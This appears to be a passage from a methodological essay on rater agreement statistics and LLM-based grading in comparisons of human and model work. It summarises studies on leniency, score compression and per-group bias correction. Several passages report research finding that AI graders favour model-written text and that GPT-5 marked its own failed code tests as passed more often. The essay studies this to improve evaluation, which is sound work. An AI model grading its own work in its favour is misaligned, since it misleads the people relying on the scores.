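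Kappa is almost uninformative when raters give nearly every item the same label. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had two people check 100 edited stories. They agreed 98% of the time on whether the edit had changed the intended feature, but kappa was 0.00 because one rater said yes to all 100 and the other to 98. Since one of them never said no, we can't tell from these ratings whether they would agree on what a failed edit looks like.

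Some researchers respond by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, reports percent agreement alongside two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which stay high when one answer dominates. For yes/no judgments, however, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus 1, so it is 0.80 in both rows of the table above and doesn't show the difference between them. Printing the four counts is better because they show that difference and also which rater is stricter. Kappa would be the same if the two raters were swapped.

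*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case from a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams. Two reviewers judged five models' answers to 11 subquestions, 55 answers in all, against yes/no criteria. They agreed on 94.5% of 200 criterion judgments, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 69%, which means that one verdict, yes or no, made up roughly four judgments in five. The other verdict was still common enough for kappa to be informative. If the 200 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.92. The true interval is probably wider, because several judgments concern the same answer, and a rater who misreads an answer may get all its criteria wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend calculating the interval by resampling whole answers rather than single judgments.

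Excluding judgments can also inflate agreement. If raters can answer "cannot assess" and the researchers drop those cases, the agreement score may leave out the hardest ones. A kappa of 0.7 after dropping 40% of the judgments is not comparable with the same kappa after dropping 5%.

### One rater or an average

Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more reliable, because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $k$ similar raters has reliability

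$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}.$$

With $\rho_1 = 0.50$ and three raters, the formula gives 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. It also accounts for the rise from 0.58 to 0.96 in the 1968 law-school study.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, studied a task with much more room for disagreement. Models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what a speaker in an interview was trying to say. Three evaluators from a trained pool of four rated each of 60 interpretations from 1 to 5 on accuracy, nuance and coherence. Depending on the criterion, the ICC was between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single evaluator and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the average of three, as Spearman–Brown predicts. These values may be somewhat too high, because Han and colleagues used a version of the ICC that ignores differences in how harsh the evaluators are and assumes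 that the same people rated everything. In this study the three evaluators changed from one interpretation to the next, so an interpretation could get a lower average just because its evaluators were harsher.

The same arithmetic tells researchers how many raters they need. In *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), three people with a background in German tax law independently awarded partial credit for 20 statements from exam solutions. All three gave the same score on only three statements, and the single-grader ICC was 0.367. The average of three graders would have a reliability of about 0.63, and reaching 0.80 would take seven graders. With a single-grader ICC of 0.50, four graders would be enough to reach 0.80.

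A study should report the reliability of the scores it actually uses. Often, two or three people score a small sample to check agreement, and then one person scores the rest. Such a study should report the reliability of a single rater, even if the reliability of the average is higher. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of averaged scores, assumes that raters' errors are independent, and averaging cannot remove a misreading that all the raters share.

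Extra raters also don't make up for too few tasks. A person or a model can get lucky on one question, and having ten raters score that answer doesn't show how well they would do on others. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes earlier research on Page's essay-grading program in elementary schools. The program was about as reliable as human raters for most pupils, but struggling writers needed more tasks or more ratings for acceptably reliable scores.

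### Separating a harsh rater from a weak response

Some raters consistently give lower scores than others. This tendency, called severity, differs from random inconsistency because it can shift all of a rater's scores in the same direction. A physics exam study shows how large the effect can be.

In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four experienced instructors score ten handwritten student answers on six skills. The ICC for total scores was 0.88. It was 0.92 for the seven answers with very high or very low scores, but 0.28 for the three in the middle. They conclude that answers showing partial understanding are hard to score consistently. The paper describes these ICCs as reliabilities of the average rater, but recalculating them from the published scores shows that 0.88 is the value for a single rater, and that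 the average of all four reaches about 0.97.

That may be true, but the scores suggest two other explanations. Generalizability theory, a method for dividing the variation in scores by source, makes them visible. Applied to the published scores, it gives these variances, in squared points:

| Source of variation | All ten answers | Three mid-level answers |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between answers | 23.3 | 1.7 |
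| Differences in raters' severity | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Single-rater ICC | 0.88 | 0.28 |

The three mid-level answers were similar in quality, with average scores between 11.5 and 14.25, so the raters had little difference to agree about. Most of their disagreement was about severity. The four instructors' averages for these answers were 14.7, 14.3, 12.7 and 10.7, and ignoring these differences in severity raises the ICC from 0.28 to 0.54. With only three answers, these estimates are imprecise and do not establish that partial understanding is especially hard to grade.

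In a second round, the same instructors used a more detailed checklist, and the ICC was 0.94 overall and 0.89 for mid-level answers. The checklist may have contributed to this agreement, but the second round also used ten different answers, so the study doesn't show how much.

Whether rater severity matters depends on how the scores are used. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of responses, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that raise or lower all the scores together. If every rater scores every response, severity can change which responses pass but not how they rank. When different raters score different responses, severity also affects the ranking.

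Many-facet Rasch models, which the measurement researcher John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, can adjust for severity even if nobody has scored everything. They estimate the quality of each response and the severity of each rater together:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{level } k)}{P(\text{level } k-1)} = q_n - d_i - s_j - t_k$$

The left side is the natural log of the odds that rater $j$ gives response $n$ level $k$ on criterion $i$ rather than the level just below. On the right, $q_n$ is the quality of the response, $d_i$ the difficulty of the criterion, $s_j$ the severity of the rater, and $t_k$ the extra difficulty of reaching level $k$. For example, if the criterion is yes/no and $q_n - d_i - t_k = 1$, a rater of average severity ($s_j = 0$) has a 73% probability of awarding the point, and a rater with $s_j = 1$ has a 50% probability.

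The statistical model can separate rater severity from response quality only if raters score some of the same responses. If Anna scores lower than Ben on the responses they both scored, the model treats her as more severe and raises its quality estimates for everything else she scored. If one panel scores all the human responses and another scores all the model responses, no such comparison is possible, so the scores can't show whether a low-scoring group wrote worse responses or had a harsher panel.

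Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied this method to an older OpenAI dataset in which 15 raters had scored news summaries by people and a range of models on the same 7-point scales. On raw averages, T5 ranked highest of the trained models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. One of these two had been scored largely by severe raters. The result shows that the choice of raters can affect who ranks highest. It does not settle who wrote the better summaries, because they could not fit one statistical model to all the writers together. They fitted a separate one to each writer's summaries, and separate fits do not automatically share a scale. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

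The usual Rasch models also assume that a rater is equally severe towards everyone, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. This assumption is the one most worth doubting when comparing people and models, because a rater may be harsh only towards writing that seems machine-made. If all the raters share that attitude, it will appear in the statistics as lower quality. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that severity can also drift over time. If raters score all the human responses first and become stricter before they score the model responses, they could create a difference between the two, so it is better to mix the responses.

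Differences in severity don't explain all disagreement between raters. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, compares three model graders using alpha, which depends on the actual scores, and rank correlation, which depends only on their order. On the measure where the graders agreed least, alpha was 0.42 and the rank correlation was nearly the same, so they disagreed about which answers were better, not just how generously to score them.

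### Why human and model responses need separate figures

Agreement calculated across human and model responses together can look acceptable even if raters cannot tell good responses from bad ones within either group. Suppose two raters apply one yes/no criterion to 100 human and 100 model responses.

| | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 1 | 81 | 9 + 9 | 82% | 0 |
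| Model responses | 81 | 1 | 9 + 9 | 82% | 0 |
| All 200 | 82 | 82 | 18 + 18 | 82% | 0.64 |

Within each group, the raters agree no more often than they would by chance. But both say yes to 90% of model responses and 10% of human ones, which raises the pooled kappa to 0.64. Two raters could produce this table without assessing any responses if they guessed the author from the style and assumed that models usually meet the criterion. A large difference between the groups inflates the ICC too, because it increases the variation between responses.

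Pooling human and model responses can also hide low agreement in one group. Raters might agree closely on model responses, which tend to follow a familiar structure, but much less on human responses that take unusual approaches, and the average would not describe either group accurately.

Few studies provide the evidence to check whether raters agree as well on human responses as on model responses. The agreement figures for *BLUEX v2* and for the interpretive responses come entirely from model-written text, so they do not show how consistently the same raters would score human work. The summarization data includes both human and model summaries, and 371 of the summaries had scores from at least two raters. Quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did not report kappa by writer because the samples were too small.

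Even when calculated separately for human and model responses, kappa and the ICC can both be low for a group whose responses are all about equally good, as with the mid-level physics answers. It therefore helps to report the typical difference in points between two raters, which does not depend on the range of quality. If raters differ by two points on both human and model responses, they are equally consistent on both, even if one ICC is much lower.

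Agreement is worth reporting separately for each criterion, as it is for each group of writers. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy criterion with a kappa of 0.9, which 80% of responses meet, and a hard one with a kappa of 0.2, which only 5% meet. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85, although the two kappas average 0.55. In the physics study, the ICC for total scores was 0.88, but the ICCs for individual criteria ranged from 0.93 for recognizing constant acceleration to 0.41 for carrying out the mathematics.

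### How much is enough?

Most papers use a table of labels to judge whether agreement is high enough. Santos and colleagues follow the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". Tang and colleagues rate an ICC below 0.50 as poor, from 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, from 0.75 to 0.90 as good, and above 0.90 as excellent. The customary minimum for Krippendorff's alpha is 0.80. *RECOM* (2026), for example, applies that minimum to three model graders, whose alpha for faithfulness was 0.853.

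These boundaries are conventions. Landis and Koch described theirs as arbitrary, and authors do not always use the same words for the same numbers. Han and colleagues call an ICC of 0.744 "acceptable", but it would be "moderate" on the scale Tang and colleagues use. Weaknesses in the statistics also affect the labels. Both rows of the first table above have 90% agreement, yet one counts as moderate and the other as substantial on Landis and Koch's scale.

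High agreement doesn't show that the scale works, either. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine models rated social media comments on a hate speech questionnaire. The models agreed well on the question about violence (alpha = 0.758), but the thresholds between its five answer options were in the wrong order, which suggests that the options did not work as successive steps from mild to severe.

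How much agreement is enough depends on the decision the scores will inform. Modest reliability can be enough to compare the average scores of people and a model over many responses, because random errors cancel across responses as they do across raters. If reliability is $\rho$, a study needs about $1/\rho$ times as many responses as it would with perfect raters to estimate an average equally precisely. A reliability of 0.50 therefore doubles the number required, which may be cheaper than training better raters. Adding responses reduces only random errors, so if one panel scores more severely than another, that difference remains however many responses they score.

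Decisions about one person or one response need much more. The typical error in a single score is

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD}\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. If the SD is 10 points, a reliability of 0.75 means a typical error of 5 points, and a 95% range of about 10 points either way. With a pass mark of 60, a score of 65 would then be too close to call. Raising reliability to 0.91 cuts the typical error to 3 points, which still leaves that score in doubt. For a pass mark, $\rho$ should also be the version of reliability that counts severity as error.

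By this reasoning, the poor agreement among the tax-law graders does not make their scores useless. Wind and colleagues treat their benchmark's automated scores as a way to compare models, not as definitive measures of legal correctness. Noise that would be unacceptable in marking one student's exam can be acceptable in a comparison over 115 questions, though less of it is acceptable when two models are nearly tied. The required reliability depends on how large a difference would change the decision, so researchers need to settle that first.

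If agreement in a pilot is too low, it makes sense to read the disagreements before adding raters, because reading them takes less work. Many may come from one ambiguous criterion that the researchers can rewrite. Others may be legitimate differences of professional judgment, and training raters until those disappear would make the scores more consistent without making them better.

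## Can a model do the grading?

Good human scoring is expensive, especially when every response needs several raters. A language model costs far less and is very consistent. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark the same 165 essays five times, and the intraclass correlation between a model's own marks was at least 0.968. But consistent marks can still be wrong, and the most important question for a shared-rubric comparison is whether they are wrong by the same amount for human and model responses.

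### How a model grader applies a rubric

In the simplest set-up, one prompt contains the task, the whole rubric, the response and instructions for reporting a score. Alternatively, a program gives the model one criterion at a time and adds up the points. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, published by the US research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches and three more elaborate ones. In criteria decomposition, a model first breaks a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. In prompt optimization, software tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice examples written by another model.

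The test used four benchmarks that experts had already scored: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers to biology questions (BioTAQ) and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA (TwistDNA). The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
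|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| One criterion at a time | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Prompt optimization | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

Giving the model the whole rubric at once was best or nearly best every time, and RAND recommends it as the default. The report's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, is relative to two weaker graders, not the other four methods. On the essays and the biology questions, the differences between this method and most of the alternatives were within the margin of error.

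Smaller models sometimes did better when they graded one criterion at a time. On the biology questions, this cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, perhaps because small models have trouble applying many criteria at once. All five models tested are well behind today's best, so the choice of method may matter less now. Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, and it cost less than a thousandth as much. Its error on the essays was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants, but on the biology questions it was not reliably better than three research assistants.

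More rubric text does not always help. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each model, and including the university's full rubric improved none of them. It raised the average error of Gemini 3 Flash by 1.26 marks out of 100. This does not necessarily contradict Nagl's finding in favour of task-specific rubrics, because a university's rubric describes First-class work in general.

RAND's results don't show how a grader would treat human and model responses to the same task, because pupils wrote all the essays and models produced everything in the other three benchmarks.

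### Errors that depend on the author

Suppose a grader's scores are on average $b_H$ points too high for human responses and $b_M$ points too high for model responses. If experts would put the models ahead by $G$ points, the grader puts them ahead by

$$G + (b_M - b_H).$$

If a grader gives every response 5 points too many, the gap between human and model scores is still correct, because the errors cancel. If it gives the extra 5 points only to model responses, the gap shifts by 5 points in the models' favor. Small errors can therefore distort the comparison if they favor one group, even though large errors that affect both groups equally do not.

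There is good reason to suspect that models favour model-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models describe the same items. The models then chose between a human and a model version, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

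| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The human column is essential because if people had also chosen GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, the simplest explanation would be that GPT-4 wrote better ones. But the human sample was small, with six assistants for each type of item, and the models are now old. The models also had to recommend an item, not score a text on a rubric, so the percentages do not show how many rubric points a model-written response would gain. Researchers at Meta have since found a similar preference for model-written sections of research papers.

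Choosing a grader from a different company may not remove this preference. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model particularly liked its own writing. The extra preference was only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Instead, the models had similar tastes, and each of the five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. (Žatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the counts behind the analysis are public.)

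Models sometimes favor their own work when scoring with a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* includes coding tasks on which a program can check every criterion. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code as when an unrelated model had. That ratio exaggerates the effect on total scores, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. A plausible cause is that a model overlooks the same bugs when grading code as when writing it. The grader is less likely to overlook a person's mistakes, which would put human writers at a disadvantage even if the grader didn't favor any particular style.

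On HealthBench, where many criteria require judgment, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of models did. Self-preference affected criteria that deduct points more than criteria that award them. In a separate test on following instructions, grading one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than grading them all together, and a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias without eliminating it. Some models graded their own responses more harshly. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was less likely to mark a failed HealthBench criterion as met in its own responses than in those of unrelated models.

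The preference can extend to other models in the grader's family. Žatuchin cites two studies that measured this effect, excluding the scores models gave their own responses. One found that responses from the grader's family gained 3.4 to 8.4 points, and the other found gains of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models.

But models do not always favour model-written text more than people do. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries in Laurito and colleagues' study, models chose its version 56% of the time and people chose it 57% of the time. Researchers therefore have to measure the error for their own task and grader.

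### Leniency and compression

A field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap shows how much a model grader's scores can differ from people's. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested two kinds of AI training on 388 employees. All of them could use Microsoft's Copilot, so the study does not compare human work with model work. GPT-4o-mini scored the documents the employees wrote. Trained raters then scored a sample without seeing the model's scores, and 61 documents received two complete human ratings.

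| Task | Model grader's mean | Human raters' mean | Difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action plan (maximum 22) | 13.8 | 9.6 | +4.2 | 0.79 |
| Communications plan (maximum 20) | 17.3 | 11.8 | +5.5 | 0.58 |

The grader agreed with the human raters less than would be expected by chance, with a weighted kappa of −0.40 for the first rater in each pair and −0.21 for the second. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.21, so the rubric was probably ambiguous.

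The negative kappas are hard to reconcile with the rank correlations. Leniency pulls weighted kappa towards zero, but kappa normally falls below zero only if one set of scores tends to go down as the other goes up, and here the two rose together. The kappas may contain a calculation error, and the difference in means is firmer evidence of leniency.

The grader's excess did not differ significantly between employees with different training. This suggests that its leniency largely cancelled out of the experiment's main comparison, although 61 documents are too few to rule out a modest difference. Leniency also caused a problem on the second task, where 68% of all documents received full marks, so the scores could not distinguish between them.

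The essays that Corsi and colleagues studied come from a Cambridge-led project on automated marking. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays from three UK universities. According to the project's report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the models gave the same degree class as human markers 35% to 65% of the time. The three models' combined marks matched the human class 35% of the time at Manchester Metropolitan, 53% at Nottingham and 63% at Cambridge.

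These models were slightly harsher than people on average, but their main fault was that they compressed marks towards the middle. On average, they gave 11.6 points too many to essays that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to Firsts (70 and above). When human marks for two essays differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

Some of this would happen even with a perfect grader. Each essay had only one official mark, and an unusually high mark is partly luck, so the essay usually deserved a mark closer to the average. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers in comparable work. If the reliability of the official marks were as low as 0.47, two essays with official marks 10 points apart would deserve marks 4.7 points apart on average. The models' marks for such essays were only 2.5 to 3 points apart, well below even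 that.

Other studies differ on leniency but also find that models compress scores. Smith, Shore and Francis had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays. The models usually gave higher average marks than people did but marked the strongest essays down, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clearly weak manuscripts and 6.8 to clearly strong ones, while two models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. A small average error can hide this compression. Among the 18 models in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), Kimi-K2.6 had an average error of −0.01 points on school essays but compressed the scores as much as the others.

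Compression distorts a comparison even if the grader applies the same rule to every response. Suppose it moves each score halfway towards 60. If the correct average is 50 for people and 70 for models, the grader's averages will be 55 and 65, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. Errors cancel only if they shift both groups' averages by the same amount in the same direction, and compression shifts groups differently when they are at different points on the scale.

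Neither prompting nor extra graders solved this in the university study. Telling the models not to compress their marks improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Averaging the three models' marks left most of the error in place, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Some of that shared error may come from mistakes in the human marks, since three good graders would all disagree with a wrong mark.

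### Correcting each group separately

The remedy is to have experts rescore a random sample of the human responses and another of the model responses. For each group, researchers subtract the grader's scores from the experts' scores, average the differences, and add that average to the grader's mean score for the whole group.

| | People | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's mean for all responses | 60 | 72 | 12 |
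| Experts' score minus grader's, in the sample | +4 | −5 | |
| Corrected mean | 64 | 67 | 3 |

Three-quarters of the models' lead came from the grader. Applying the same correction to humans and models would not have revealed this. With samples of equal size, the average difference is −0.5, so the correction would lower both means by half a point and leave the gap at 12.

The precision of the corrected gap depends on how many responses the experts rescore. If the differences between expert and grader scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and experts rescore 50 responses from each group, each correction has a standard error of 8/√50, or about 1.1 points. The gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 6. The models may be ahead, but the interval is too wide to be sure. Halving the uncertainty would take 200 rescored responses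 from each group.

The samples have to be random, because experts who rescore only the surprising results will get an unrepresentative estimate of the grader's error. The experts also should not know the author or the grader's score. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes such a check on work that people produced with help from different models. Three people rescored a random sample on the grader's rubrics without knowing which model had helped. The grader agreed with them more closely on work done with Claude models than on work done with GPT models. Errors can also differ by criterion, as *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found for separate essay traits, so a study that reports scores by criterion needs a correction for each one.

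This method is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For the mean score of group $g$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \bar{f}_g + \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{j=1}^{n_g}(y_j - f_j).$$

Here $\bar{f}_g$ is the grader's mean score over all the group's responses, $n_g is the number of responses that experts rescored, and $y_j$ and $f_j$ are the expert's and the grader's scores for rescored response $j$. Any average error in the grader's scores raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so the estimate is right on average however biased the grader is. The same approach works for other quantities, such as regression coefficients.

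A poor grader makes the estimate less precise. A refinement therefore multiplies the grader's scores by a number $\lambda$ in both terms. If they contain no information, $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is just the experts' mean. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large number of model-graded responses, $n$ expert scores are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

expert scores without a grader, where $r$ is the correlation between grader and experts within the group. At a correlation of 0.8, 50 expert scores do the work of about 139. At 0.4, they do the work of only 60, so the grader saves little expert time.

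The correction fixes the average for each group, including the part of the error due to compression, but it does not fix individual scores. Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 marks to every score from Claude, which reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. When they also stretched the marks to match the spread of human marks, the average error rose to 7.6, because stretching magnified the mistakes along with the real differences. The average can be accurate even when the ranking is almost random. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) showed models example essays with their marks before having them mark physics essays. The average mark came close to the human one, but the rank correlation stayed near zero. The correction also takes the experts' scores as the standard, so any bias the experts have against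 one group remains.

### When a model grader is enough

A model grader is often good enough to rank similar models, such as successive versions of one system. Their responses tend to be similar, so much of the grading error is likely to be common to all of them. The grader should come from an unrelated family, since a preference of 3 to 12 points for its own family could easily decide a close ranking. Even then, experts should check a few responses from each model if the top scores are close.

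Agreement with human markers also depends on the task. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, the model's rank correlations with human markers were above 0.6 for structured questions and above 0.83 for plots that students produced with code. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the structured questions, so those results may not carry over to students' answers. The low correlations for essays may partly reflect disagreement among the human markers, but they give no reason to rely on the model.

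A model's grading performance in one setting only weakly predicts its performance in another. Of the three models, GPT-5.4 ranked essays most like the human markers at Cambridge but least like them at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the mix of strong and weak essays explained only about an eighth of the gap in accuracy between the two universities.

Any direct comparison of people and models still needs human raters, though scoring a random sample of responses from each group can be enough if only the averages matter. Decisions about individual responses need more human scoring, which is one reason testing organizations set acceptance standards for automated scoring. A grader that pulls marks towards the middle is least accurate on the best and worst work, so experts need to score responses at both extremes as well as those near a pass mark.

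## What have comparisons of people and models found?

Since October 2025, four large studies have compared models with experienced professionals on open-ended work. The earliest found the professionals slightly ahead, and the three from 2026 found the best models ahead. Only one of the four relied mainly on a rubric. In two others, experts chose between responses, and the remaining study combined choices with scores.

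### Professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison closest to ordinary paid work. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in sectors such as finance, healthcare and government. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on work they had produced, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. The published results cover 220 of the tasks, five per occupation.

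Other professionals in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled human and model versions without a rubric, spending over an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time.

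That percentage makes the contest look closer than it was, because ties count in the model's favour. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the professionals and a share $t$ of comparisons are ties. The model wins half of the rest, so it scores

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

If ties count as wins and 10% of comparisons are ties, a model that is as good as the people it is compared with would score 55%, not 50%. The figure to look for is therefore the share of wins alone, which the research group Epoch AI shows by default in its chart of GDPval results.

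The graders agreed 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, they would agree this often if each independently picked the better version 82.4% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A model that was better on every task would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. Disagreement among graders therefore hardly affects a result near 50%, but it makes a large lead look smaller. The effect is probably weaker than this calculation suggests, because graders should agree more often when one version is obviously better.

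According to graders, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, including formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and prompting it to check its own files raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. A rubric that gave most of its points to correct figures might well have put GPT-5 first.

These results are now out of date. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 13.7% on GDPval, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, again counting ties. OpenAI's later announcements don't include a comparable figure. For its July models, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Elo ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA, which compare models with one another rather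 than with professionals. The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, as EconoTimes (October 2026) noted. Developers could have tuned their models on the 220 tasks, since OpenAI published the prompts and files in 2025, but models improved on so many other tests in the same period that this probably explains little of the rise.

GDPval tests one attempt at a fully specified task. In most jobs, people first have to find out what the client wants, and models did worse when given less context. The tasks also exclude work that depends on talking to colleagues, proprietary software or unwritten knowledge. Since graders only ranked the versions, a win doesn't mean that a client could have used the work without changes.

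### Answers for law students

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) also used pairwise choice, but on much shorter work. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions of the kind that students ask in office hours. The researchers selected 40, and each professor answered ten that other professors had written. The instructions were to write for about three minutes and do no research. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, both Google systems, answered the same questions at a similar length. NotebookLM could consult the casebook that all the professors teach from.

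The professors then made 2,918 blind choices between two answers, picking the one they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers and could not declare a tie. Some choices were between the two models' answers. When the choice was between a professor's answer and a model's, they chose the model's 75% of the time, with little difference between questions about doctrine, hypothetical cases and policy. Every professor chose the models' answers more often than colleagues', and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%.

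Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the models, so the models easily beat the average professor but only matched the best. Professors also varied in how often judges flagged their answers as harmful to learning. Judges flagged 12.1% of professors' answers overall and 3.5% of the models' answers, but the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so at least one professor was flagged less often than either model.

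Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, not just a shared liking for the models' answers. They base this on how often two professors who saw the same pair made the same choice. Agreement on pairs with Gemini averaged about 77% for policy questions, 68% for questions about a particular case or statute, and 65% for other questions. If two professors had each picked Gemini at random 75.9% of the time, they would have agreed on 63% of pairs, because 0.759² + 0.241² = 0.63. The evidence for a shared standard is therefore good for policy questions but weak for the others.

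The time limit also makes the result hard to interpret. The researchers set the models a target of about 90 words, based on the length of the answers the professors had supplied with their questions. A professor typing 40 words a minute would need more than two of the three minutes to write that much, leaving less than a minute to think or check. Three minutes may be all a student can expect from a busy professor, and if so the comparison is fair for that setting, but it does not show that the models understand contract law better than the professors do.

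To include newer models, Salinas and colleagues used another model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge, after checking that its choices matched the majority of the professors about as well as the best-matching professor's did. Maverick ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the professors below every model tested. The check supports using Maverick to rank models against each other, but it is weaker support for the size of the gap between models and people, because model graders tend to score model-written text higher.

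The study did not test whether students would learn more from the models' answers. Salinas and colleagues mention an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people retained slightly less after reading model-written summaries than after an ordinary web search. Their own study tested only single answers, while a professor in office hours can ask what the student has misunderstood.

### Peer review, one criticism at a time

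Reviews of scientific papers are easier to check than legal advice, because an expert can compare each criticism with the paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues did this with a rubric in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the official reviews written by scientists. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to supplementary files, code and web search.

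Forty-five scientists who knew the papers' subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those rated above 0, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. In the table, a criticism passes all three tests only if its significance was rated 2.

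| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
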